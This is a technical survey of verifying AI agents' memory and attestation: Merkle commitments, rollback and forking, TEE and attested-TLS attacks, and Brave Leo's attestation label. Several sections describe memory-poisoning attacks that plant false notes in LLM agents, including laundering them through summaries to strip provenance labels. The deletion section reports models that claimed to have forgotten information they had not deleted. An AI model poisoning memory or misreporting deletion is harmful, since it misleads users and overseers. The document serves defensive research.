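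Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the rent. Evidence that nobody has altered the agent's memory store does not show which entries the search returned. Evidence about the search does not show that the agent's program put those entries into the prompt and added nothing else. A digest of the prompt establishes what the model received, but the search may have missed a newer note in the store with the landlord's new account number.

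Researchers have built systems that prove the search step was carried out correctly. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that publishes a commitment to each snapshot of its database. If a user challenges a result, the service proves that its published search procedure gives that result on that snapshot, without revealing the other entries. *Atlas* (2026) does this for a widely used search method. On a benchmark of a million items, a proof took 0.8 seconds to produce and 40 milliseconds to check. Both systems prove approximate searches, which are fast because they skip most entries, so a valid proof does not show that the agent found the most relevant note.

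The system in *Authorization Before Context* (2026) records which memory items entered the prompt, where each came from and why the program admitted it. *KNOX* (2026) describes protected hardware that signs a statement for every step of an agent's run, including each model call.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree combines the digests of many entries into a single digest called the root. Take a store with four notes:

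- m₁: "Prefers short answers"
- m₂: "Allergic to penicillin"
- m₃: "Sister's birthday is 4 May"
- m₄: "Rent goes to account 4471"

Using a hash function H, the program hashes each note, then joins the results in pairs and hashes them again:

L₁ = H(m₁), L₂ = H(m₂), L₃ = H(m₃), L₄ = H(m₄)

A = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

R = H(A ‖ B)

If someone changes the account in m₄ to 8820, L₄, B and R change, while L₁, L₂, L₃ and A stay the same. An app that saved only the 32-byte R can tell that something in the store has changed.

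The service can also use the tree to prove that one note is present without showing the others. To prove to a pharmacy that m₂ is in the store, the service sends m₂, L₁ and B. The pharmacy's software computes L₂ from m₂, A from L₁ and L₂, and the root from A and B, then compares the result with the attested R. In a store with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

However, the pharmacy could probably work out the other notes too. Personal facts are short and follow predictable patterns, so anyone who guesses the wording can hash every possibility. An ordinary laptop can test all 3.66 million combinations of 366 birthdays and 10,000 four-digit account endings against B in seconds.

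A salted commitment prevents this. The program draws a long random number rᵢ for each note and computes Lᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ mᵢ). It reveals r₂ along with m₂ and keeps the other three random numbers secret, which makes guessing the other notes infeasible. *MemMark* (2026) also hashes a random value into each commitment, and seals each session's commitments under a signed root.

Proving that an agent's memory lacks an entry is harder than proving that it contains one. If the program sorts the entries by identifier, two neighbouring entries can be used to prove that no entry has an identifier between theirs. But a user is more likely to want to know that the agent holds nothing about their health, which digests cannot prove because they carry no information about what the entries mean.

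### Rollback and forking

A signature on R shows that the root is genuine but not that it is the latest. Suppose the landlord changes banks on Monday, and the agent replaces m₄ and signs a new root. On Tuesday the operator restores Sunday's copy of the store (a rollback), by mistake or on purpose. Every entry and signature in that copy is valid, and the agent pays the old account.

In a fork, two copies of the agent continue with separate histories. The user's phone might reach a copy that knows the new account, while the laptop reaches one that doesn't. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes how an attacker can fork a program in a TEE by restarting it with an older saved state or by launching a second copy. Both copies would pass attestation because they run the same approved code.

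A monotonic counter, which can only go up, protects against rollback. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the program increases the counter at each save and stores the new value with the data. If Sunday's copy carries the number 7 and the counter reads 8, the program can detect that the copy is old. But each increase takes several milliseconds, a crash at the wrong moment can make an honest server look like an attacker, and the counter normally belongs to one machine, so the provider can't move the agent to another server.

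Counters also don't stop cloning. *No Forking Way* (2023) explains that an operator can run two copies of a program between counter updates, when both would read the same value and pass the check. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) adds that programs using SGX, one of Intel's TEEs, have no hardware counters in the cloud, and that complete protection against forks requires a trusted third party.

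A transparency log could fill that role. If the agent's operator has to publish every new root there, an app can fetch the latest one and reject Sunday's. The phone and the laptop would get the same sequence of roots unless the log's operator showed them different versions. But the entries for one user's memory would also reveal how often that person talks to the agent.

The user's devices can do part of this work. Each device saves the last root and version number it saw, then requires evidence that the current memory continues from that version. *No Forking Way* notes that clients who trust each other can detect forks by themselves. One person's phone and laptop usually trust each other, though strangers who share a server may not.

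| Safeguard | Old copy restored | Two histories at once | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | Detected at restart | Missed if copies run between updates | Tied to one machine |
| Public log of roots | Detected if the app asks for the latest root | Detected if everyone sees the same log | Reveals when the user is active |
| Digest on the user's devices | Detected by a device that saw the newer root | Detected once the devices compare | A new device has nothing to compare |

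Users sometimes want a rollback, and *ChronoMem* (2026) lets them ask in plain language to return an agent's whole memory to an earlier version. A check could tell this from an attack if the program saved the old contents under a new version number, together with the user's signed request. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat a payment or regain a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

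### Designs that attest memory

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that runs agents inside a TEE and keeps their long-term memory in an encrypted log on ordinary storage. Each log entry carries a trusted counter value, which Omega checks when it reads the entry. The user receives a signed report on the hardware, the platform, the agent's code, the model, the policy, the input and the result. The report does not cover the memory's contents, so the user relies on the measured code to reject an old or altered log. The evaluation ran without measured start-up or isolation between agents, which are both protections in the design.

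Other designs sign the memory operations themselves. *MutMem-V2* (2026) specifies signed requests and receipts for each recall, which a separate program can verify. Its predecessor, *MutMem* (2026), compares similar systems, including one that lets a user move hashed memories between agents.

Researchers have tested few of these designs beyond prototypes and simulated attacks. The May 2026 survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* found protection for persistent memory much less mature than protection for running a model. One open problem it listed was a database inside a TEE that attests every retrieval. There is little evidence so far that such a system would work in an everyday assistant.

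### False entries that pass the check

In a memory poisoning attack, someone places text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, so that the agent saves a false note. The agent's own program signs the note, adds it to the tree and updates the root. Every later integrity check passes because nobody has altered the saved data.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into three steps, in which the agent has to write the false note, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Published success rates are hard to compare, partly because they refer to different steps. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an early attack that got its notes written in over 95% of attempts and changed the agent's behaviour in over 70% on most datasets, but mostly under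 idealised conditions.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the planting and retrieval of false memories separately. When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved memories through a tool, optimised text planted false preferences in nearly 100% of attempts, while a simpler attack succeeded in fewer than 5%. Across the models tested, the software later retrieved the false notes for 90–95% of questions on related topics and 3–8% of questions on distant ones. A false note about payments could therefore stay unnoticed until the user asks about a payment.

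Attackers can still poison memory systems that save only selected information, and *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% against such systems. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared several memory systems over many sessions and found that all were vulnerable, though some resisted attacks better than others. According to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), some systems also leave users no trace of the planted note to inspect.

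Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested directly whether signatures and Merkle proofs stop such attacks. They scripted three attacks and ran each against three levels of defence:

| Defence | Note signed with an unknown key | Note planted through a permitted route | Note laundered through the agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
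| Signatures and Merkle proofs | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| The same, plus a record of sources | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The tests were scripts with fixed outcomes, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often real attacks would succeed. Ouyang and Hou also ran a small trial with GPT-5.3-codex, in which the agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. The agent made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with the full defence. The latter result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

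The record of sources works by passing on a warning label. Each entry has a level from 0, for the user's own words, to 3, for outside content. A new entry c takes the worst level among the entries p that influenced it by more than a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

Here w is the estimated influence, from 0 to 1, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the agent writes a summary from a user's message (level 0, influence 0.9) and a web page (level 3, influence 0.6). The summary gets level 3. The agent can still recall it, but a gate stops the agent from using it to justify a payment.

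Repeated summaries can remove the label. If influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, it is about 0.22 at the fifth, which is below the threshold. The new entry then has no strong source, so the formula gives it level 0. Ouyang and Hou calculate that a chain of five needs a threshold of 0.10 or less, though a lower threshold will probably flag more harmless notes.

In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it, or if a person or another model approved it on a screen that shows the exact value, its source and the original instruction. Jiang and colleagues proved this property with a proof-checking program, assuming that the software labels sources and displays values correctly. When models were the approvers, no attack succeeded in their tests on the Trojan Hippo benchmark.

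An approval in this system means that the value may be used, not that it is correct. After a user approves an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use that number with the same tool again without asking, even for another purpose or amount. One careless approval of a false m₄ could therefore misdirect every later rent payment.

Software can check whether a few kinds of memory entry are true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) considers a false note that the agent has already carried out a safety step. Its program ignores the note and looks for the step in a separate, tamper-evident record of the agent's actions. No such record exists for most facts about a user's life, such as where their landlord banks.

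### Whether the model used an entry

Even a digest of the full context shows only that the model received a memory entry. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that users and developers lack tools to trace how retrieved memories influenced an answer. Part of the difficulty, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, is that a model can produce text that agrees with a retrieved document using only what it learned in training, and the output looks the same as if it had used the document.

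*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested six models with and without the supporting passage. Without it, they still produced the right value for 33–84% of the claims they had memorised, compared with 10–60% of the claims that depended on the passage. Once the passage was in the prompt, the measured signals no longer separated the two groups. To tell whether an answer depended on a memory entry, a checker would have to run the model again without the entry and compare the results.

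It should be easier to test whether an answer relied on personal notes because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training, but the same fact may also appear in a recent message or another note. *AttnTrace* (2025) traces an answer back to passages in the model's context in about 10 to 20 seconds. An app could truthfully list the notes the model received without such evidence, but would need it to label an answer "based on your memory".

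### Proof of deletion

When a user deletes m₂, the service can publish a new root and show that the entry is no longer in the tree. But the content of m₂ may remain elsewhere. *Forget the Lineage* lists four such places: summaries written from the deleted message, unused database pages, index files and backups. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 also writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gave agents made-up secrets, had them build lasting summaries, and then deleted the original records. The agents could still reproduce secrets exactly, sometimes from notes that did not contain them word for word.

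Facts can remain recoverable even after a user deletes both the original messages and the summaries derived from them. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts by removing the session in which the user disclosed each one, along with everything the agent had derived from that session. The share of facts the assistants recovered when questioned fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85–99% were still recoverable from the remaining memory, because only 1.8% of the evidence came from the same session as the disclosure. For example, someone who deletes the message "I'm pregnant" may have asked about prenatal vitamins in several other chats. In a system that stored only raw messages, searching for related entries and deleting them still left about 60% of the facts recoverable.

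An agent's claim that it has deleted information is poor evidence that it did. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that models failed to delete information on request even when they claimed to have forgotten it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) includes a memory system in which a request to forget can overwrite a note but never delete one.

Audit records can also conflict with deletion. In MemLineage, a deletion adds a signed marker to the log and leaves the original entry's digest in place, so that nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace. If that digest is a salted commitment, the service can destroy the text and the salt, and nobody can then recover the text by testing guesses against the digest.

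*Forget the Lineage* proposes cryptographic erasure, in which a service stores data only in encrypted form and deletes it by destroying the key, which also makes encrypted copies in backups unreadable. A TEE could add evidence that only measured code ever held the key and that this code erased it. Neither would cover text that had already left the service in readable form, such as in an email the agent sent. An app could therefore support the statement "key destroyed on 3 December" much more easily than "forgotten".

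### Whether memory belongs in the attested identity

The certificates in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* become invalid when an agent's tools change, but not when its memories or preferences do. Zhou justifies this with the "capability-context separation". Tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while context determines which actions the agent chooses and changes with every interaction. If the hash included memory, a busy user's agent might need new approvals many times a day, and people would probably start approving them without reading.

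Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, also leave the weights and skills out of the agent's identity digest, which covers only its mandate, its forbidden actions and the limit of its authority. A gate that the agent cannot modify evaluates each action by its effect. They prove that, whatever the agent learns, its chance of exceeding its authority is no greater than the combined chance of errors in that evaluation, the software and the cryptography. In a test with 32 disguised attempts, a gate that relied on names and stated intentions let 75% through, and one that also traced which files the program opened let none through.

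But an agent can do a lot of harm within its authority. A false m₄ adds no tool or permission, but it can still make the agent pay the rent to a stranger. A gate that allows payments would let this one through unless the operator had restricted the recipients. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an attack in which a stored preference makes an agent choose a riskier email tool. After the user corrects the agent in conversation, it can return to that tool because the preference is still in storage. Storing the preference would not invalidate one of Zhou's certificates, although installing the riskier tool would. Zhou's framework does keep signed records that help an investigator find where poisoned content entered, but only after the event.

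*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) takes the opposite approach and includes memory in the digest of an agent's identity, together with a history of events, knowledge and beliefs. Memory can still change, but each change must preserve the record of earlier events. A verifier can check whether the new state follows properly from the old one, so nobody has to publish an expected value in advance. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also treats memory as part of what makes an agent the same agent over time, and raises the question of which of two copies would be the original. A Merkle root can't show which one is, because both copies have the same root until one stores something new.

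Keeping two digests seems more practical than choosing between these positions. The digest of the weights and tools should match an approved value, and the memory root should continue from the last one that the user's devices saved. An interface could then ask the user to approve new tools and review new memories. A memory containing a false account number would still pass both checks, so the user would have to spot the error during review.

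## Formal proofs and laboratory attacks on attestation itself

Hardware evidence about an agent's weights, tools or memory is useful only if the user's app is connected to the machine that produced it, and only if that machine's chip measured and signed correctly. Since late 2024, researchers have shown that both conditions can fail even when every signature is valid.

### How a connection can end at the wrong machine

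An app normally connects to a server over TLS, which begins each connection with a handshake. The app and the server each send half of a key agreement, from which both compute a secret, g^xy, that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The server then sends a certificate containing a public key and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. Both sides use the secret and these messages to derive the keys that encrypt the conversation.

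Attested TLS adds hardware evidence to this procedure. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) groups designs by whether the hardware signs the evidence before, during or after the handshake. Signing during the handshake seems convenient because the app can check what it is connecting to before it sends any user data.

In a diversion attack, the user's connection goes to a different machine that runs the same approved program. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed this attack formally. According to slides from the developers' conference FOSDEM (2026), the attack is possible because the server shows no ordinary website certificate and the measurement doesn't cover the server's name. The evidence therefore identifies the software but not whose computer it is on. An attacker needs control of the network path and a compromised machine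 elsewhere. An app can defend against this by checking the server's name through a certificate authority as well as checking the evidence.

In a relay attack, the attacker's machine answers the user but passes along evidence from a genuine machine. This breaks the guarantee that the evidence comes from the machine the user is connected to.

### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

Hardware evidence has a field for software-supplied data, which designers use to tie the evidence to a connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven choices for this field, using AI agents as their example. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. The model assumes that an attacker can read, block and alter every message but cannot break the encryption. ProVerif tries to prove that a property holds in every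 possible run and can often produce an attack if the property fails.

The property here concerns a piece of evidence, ev, and the secrets of two connections, x and y:

client accepts ev with secret x, and server issued ev with secret y ⇒ x = y

If x and y can differ, an attacker can move evidence from one connection to another. Sardar and colleagues tested the property for the shared secret g^xy, for the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and for the application key that encrypts what the user types. Binding evidence to the application key is the strongest result and implies the other two.

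| Data in the evidence | Systems that use it |
|---|---|
| Nonce from the client's TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, earlier specification |
| Separate attestation nonce | None named |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's opening message) | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
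| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Early version of an IETF draft, since withdrawn |

Cocos AI is a platform for running AI workloads in protected virtual machines, Contrast is an Edgeless Systems product, and Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. All seven choices allowed relay attacks. Sardar (2026) reported in a message to an IETF mailing list, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that none of the designs analysed as of March bound the evidence even to g^xy.

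Choosing better data for the hardware to sign would help only partly. The hardware could not sign the application key, because the server sends the evidence in its certificate, before that key exists. The key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake.

Trail of Bits, a security company, had reviewed Private Processing in 2025 without finding the problem. One of its staff told Sardar that the review used no formal methods. The flaw is in the design, so reviewers looking for programming errors could easily miss it.

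The proofs apply to models of the protocols, not running products, and the models cover only connections where only the server authenticates itself. The evidence for the flaw is still strong. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September 2026 IETF draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, says that several IETF participants reproduced the results, some with their own models and a working demonstration. The draft reports no attack on real users.

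### Whether the attacker needs a stolen key

The flaw in Cocos AI is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697. The US government's NVD page, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. An attacker must first extract the session's private key from the TEE. The page lists three ways to do this: physical access, transient execution attacks (which exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively), and side channels such as timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and classifies the attack as local and highly complex.

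In their September draft, however, Sardar and colleagues write that attestation during the handshake fails "even without physical access". This is partly a matter of wording, because two of the routes on the NVD page can use software alone. The draft also includes cases where an attacker can predict or copy a key without breaking into the TEE. For example, a virtual machine might start from a cloned state and repeat its random numbers, or whoever installs the key might keep a copy. Some AMD processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not show a weakness in any particular attested TLS product.

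The larger difference is in what each design requires of an attacker. In the July slides by Sardar and colleagues, the attack on evidence that contains only the client's nonce needs no stolen key, since the attacker forwards the nonce and returns the evidence. If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. Meta's earlier specification used only the nonce, while Cocos AI and Contrast include the key. "Without physical access" therefore describes the nonce-only design well, but it doesn't mean that anyone on the network can use this flaw to impersonate Cocos AI. Meta's updated specification adds the public key, so an attacker would now need the private one, but the September draft still lists Meta's system as vulnerable.

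Some later advisories involve simpler errors. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept AMD hardware evidence whose binding field was empty or missing, and rated the problem 9.1. An attacker would probably not need a stolen key to exploit this, but a design that attests after the handshake could have the same bug if it checked the evidence carelessly. The draft also counts a critical flaw in Contrast, whose generated policies failed to detect some substituted software images. That flaw concerns which software is running rather than how evidence is bound to a connection, so the number of advisories makes the case against attesting during the handshake look somewhat stronger than it is.

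The draft compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is not very informative because one of the hardware attacks, TEE.fail, has no score. The hardware makers are not fixing it because they consider physical attacks out of scope, not because the damage is small.

### Attestation after the handshake and the vendors' replies

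One proposed repair keeps the evidence in the handshake and adds a value that ties the evidence to the handshake key. Sardar and colleagues prefer to complete the handshake first and then request evidence over the encrypted connection, where it can be bound to the application key. In April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, but Sardar also co-wrote the IETF proposal for it, so independent analysis would be valuable.

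With this change, a user's app opens the encrypted connection before it knows what is at the other end, so it has to hold back the user's question and any stored notes until the attestation check passes. The app can later repeat the check without reconnecting, which suits an agent that works for hours.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina reply for Cocos AI. They accept the analysis and agree that the product's protection against relays depends entirely on the private key staying inside the TEE. They also point out that the evidence still verifies the platform's software and that every connection uses a new key. They plan to add the handshake repair first and explore attestation after the handshake later. When the NVD page appeared in March, it listed no patch, only mitigations such as updating firmware and requiring certificates from a known authority.

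Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks in July, with a severity of 7.4. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived the same month. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation. The researchers' timeline includes no acknowledgement from Meta. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company is meanwhile extending the system to its AI glasses.

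Press coverage was more alarming, as in SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects that the researchers broke one protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software and has an interest in this reading, but the reading fits the proofs, which assume that the hardware works.

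### Attacks on the hardware

A TEE encrypts data before the processor sends it to the server's memory modules. Several recent attacks observe or disturb that encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

BadRAM, which researchers disclosed in December 2024, gives a processor false information about where its memory is. On AMD's SEV-SNP, an attacker could use it to put a backdoor in a protected virtual machine without the owner noticing. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory when a server starts. In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, a $50 interposer that avoids those checks by interfering only after start-up. According to KU Leuven (2025), the attack leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a cloud provider or an insider with limited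 physical access could use it to compromise remote attestation, and that preventing it would require redesigned memory encryption.

Battering RAM works only with an older type of memory, DDR4. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, showed that an interposer could also extract secrets from servers with the current type, DDR5. Hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack affects Intel's TDX and the latest version of SEV-SNP, and that it also affects Nvidia's GPU attestation because the GPU's evidence relies on a protected virtual machine. The attack is therefore directly relevant to the prototypes that measure a model's weights on a GPU.

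An attacker who steals a signing key can use it to forge evidence for any computer. A verifier can reject the key after someone discovers the theft, but the forged evidence itself contains no sign of the theft.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness, the lack of a freshness guarantee in large TEEs. These TEEs keep memory confidential, but the processor cannot check whether it is reading the latest data. The attack uses a device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. This is the hardware equivalent of restoring an old copy of an agent's notes. The parts cost $159, and the attacker needs control of the host's software and brief physical access once to install the device.

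On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The chip then signed a valid report containing the measurement of a trusted program. An operator could in principle use such a report to pass off a server running a cheaper model as the approved one, and the user's app would accept the signature, nonce and digest.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop could read another customer's memory only in TDX's default mode. The stronger integrity mode prevents this but not the forged measurement. DDRop also disturbs protected machines on AMD hardware, although De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged measurements only for Intel TDX.

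The Fabricked attack, from 2026, needs no physical access. An attacker with administrative control of a server exploits a missing check in AMD's firmware to change how the server routes memory traffic, which undermines the isolation of protected virtual machines. Sardar and colleagues list its severity as 5.9. A firmware update can fix a flaw like this. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse evidence from machines without the update, but the reports don't show whether someone has installed an interposer.

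| Attack | Guarantee that fails | Access needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Integrity of protected memory and its attestation | Control of the server and a memory module | Memory checks at start-up |
| Battering RAM | The same, including on servers with start-up checks | Limited physical access; DDR4 memory | Redesigned memory encryption |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of data and signing keys | Physical access; DDR5 memory | Physical security; AMD plans no fix |
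| Fabricked | Isolation of AMD virtual machines | Administrative control | Firmware update |
| DDRop | Freshness of memory; on Intel TDX, a true launch measurement | Control of the host and one brief visit | Memory protection that guarantees freshness |

### Whether physical access counts

The chip makers do not promise to prevent interposer attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, AMD states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope, although it accepts that the DDR4 attacks can reach the attestation keys of SGX, its older TEE.

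This position is defensible. Guaranteeing freshness for all of a large server's memory would add a lot of overhead, and data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks. A remote attacker can't install an interposer. Many customers mainly want protection from other customers and from malicious software on the host, and these attacks don't remove that protection when the building is secure.

But the industry also markets TEEs as protection from the company that owns the building. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition includes protection from people with physical access. The consortium excludes invasive attacks on the chip, but an interposer leaves the chip intact, so that exclusion doesn't cover it. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, an attacker could get the necessary access through technicians who can reach the racks, tampering during delivery, or legal compulsion.

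Server ownership matters a great deal for AI agents. An operator who rents machines from a large cloud company would need help from someone inside that company to install an interposer. An operator with its own servers already has the access it needs, and the operator is the party the user wants to check. The evidence may look the same in both cases. The 2024 talk *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argued that where people run their TEEs matters and that current attestation is insufficient.

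A verifier could accept only chips that a known data centre has registered as its own. This would also help against diversion attacks, because the chip in a compromised machine elsewhere would not be registered. However, Sardar and colleagues note that the verifier needs a trustworthy way to learn the identifiers of legitimate chips.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the technology as having vulnerabilities and lacking security certifications, but still providing "significant defence-in-depth". That seems a fair description of its value to an agent's user. With attestation, an operator could still swap a model secretly, but would have to tamper with hardware or exploit a flaw instead of editing a settings file.

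### Cryptographic risk to attestation signatures

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not name the algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

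Attestation depends on several signatures, including those on the chip's report, the manufacturer's certificates and the entries in a transparency log. Anyone who could forge the signatures of a widely used chip could produce false evidence without access to a server. The public cannot yet tell whether the affected algorithms include any that attestation uses. Engineers were already discussing how to move attested TLS to post-quantum algorithms, and in April Sardar described that debate as ongoing.

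### Who remains to be trusted when every check passes

Even when the connection is bound correctly, nobody has tampered with the server and the digest matches, the user still depends on the chip's manufacturer, whoever published the expected digest and the people who reviewed the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes ways to make publishers and reviewers accountable, but has to assume that the hardware is correct.

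Nobody has a scalable way to confirm that a physical chip matches its published design, because chips have no equivalent of a reproducible build. Apple takes high-resolution images of hardware during manufacturing and has a third party oversee audits at its data centres. A customer could also have random samples inspected. These measures make tampering riskier, but they give less certainty than a matching digest. In slides on European data sovereignty, Sardar (2026) adds that European users depend on chip makers outside Europe and that supply-chain attacks are possible.

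For software, the framework defines three levels of review. At the first level, the company that wrote the program reviews it internally and signs an endorsement containing the program's digest and, optionally, an expiry date. The company publishes the endorsement in a transparency log run by someone else, and the user's app checks that the attested digest has a valid entry. The company can't later deny having released that version, but it could delay log updates for selected users to keep them on an older, vulnerable one.

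A log entry shows only that someone published a statement, not that the statement is true. Monitors have to read the log and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. If a reviewer finds a flaw, the company can let the endorsement expire. An app would then need to show that a program it accepted yesterday no longer has a valid endorsement, even though the program has not changed.

The second level adds outside reviewers who get private access to the source. They build the program themselves and sign a certificate for the resulting digest. An app shouldn't simply count these certificates, because a certificate may record a serious flaw. Outside review takes time, so the framework allows a company to release an urgent security fix first, with a signed promise of a review by a certain date. An accurate interface would label such a program "review pending".

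At the third level, the source is public and anyone can review it, but reviewers may still miss flaws. Serious bugs such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell occurred in open-source programs with large communities. A review may also cover something other than what users receive. The framework's example is an audit of Amazon's Nitro system, which came with no technical guarantee that the audited design matched the one in production.

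Reviewers who can't build a program themselves may rely on a trusted builder, a service that compiles the source and signs a record of the build. This saves work but adds another party to trust. Google's Oak project reduces that dependence by running builders on both Microsoft-owned GitHub and Google's cloud. The framework also allows a program to generate formal proofs of specific security properties in place of human review. The ProVerif results show why this could be useful for protocols, but a proof covers only the property that someone thought to state.

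Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a path traversal flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. Such a flaw lets a request reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use. Apple publishes the source code of key security components and lets outside researchers inspect the software. The researcher who found the flaw received $150,000. Attestation could not have warned users about it, because a server running the flawed version would have reported the same digest that users' devices check for.

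## AI products that show users an attestation result

Several products, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, require a server to pass an attestation check before it receives a user's data. Most of them run the check in the background. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, instead put the result on screen next to a model's name.

### Brave Leo's green label

On 20 November 2025, Brave added the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 as an option in Leo, its browser's built-in AI assistant, for users of Nightly, the browser's test version. The model ran on servers operated by NEAR AI. The menu described the option as "Verifiably Private with NEAR AI TEE", and a green label showed that the server had passed the attestation check.

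Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* justifies the feature on the grounds that users should be able to verify the company's privacy promises and confirm that answers come from the model they expect or pay for. Brave cited the paper by Cai and colleagues on model substitution, along with a backlash against ChatGPT, as evidence that providers may have an incentive to switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone.

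After the user picked DeepSeek, Brave's servers checked the evidence from NEAR AI and sent the result to the browser, which displayed it without checking the evidence itself. According to Brave, a pass meant that the answers came from a genuine Nvidia TEE running a specific version of NEAR AI's open-source server program. This is evidence of which program ran, but such programs can usually load many different models, so it may not show which model answered.

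Brave went further in the same post, writing that the attestation reports included hashes of the loaded model and that checking them gave "absolute assurance" that the expected model was running unmodified. This now looks overstated. Antipov (2026), in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that in October 2026 Leo's attestation still did not prove which weights were in memory. Leo was using a different model by then, so the article doesn't show what the 2025 reports contained, but Brave is unlikely to have had a working check of the weights and then dropped it.

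The label was worded more carefully than the post, since "verifiably private" is not a claim about which model is running. Other people still drew the stronger conclusion. Privacy Guides' *Brave Announces Verifiable and Transparent TEE Support in Leo* told readers that the technology lets users confirm "they're using the desired LLM". In a thread on Brave's forum, *Erratic Behavior of Leo AI*, a staff member contrasted most of Leo's models, where the user has to "trust brave", with the NEAR AI option, where "you can verify it yourself". The user replied with a summary that included "My browser verifies the hash", which was a reasonable reading of the staff member's explanation but was wrong.

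### What changed in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Brave announced a new version of the feature that uses GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The new version is available in the browser's ordinary release, but Brave still calls it a beta and users have to select the model themselves. The browser has 128 million monthly users, according to Goodtech's *Brave Leo*.

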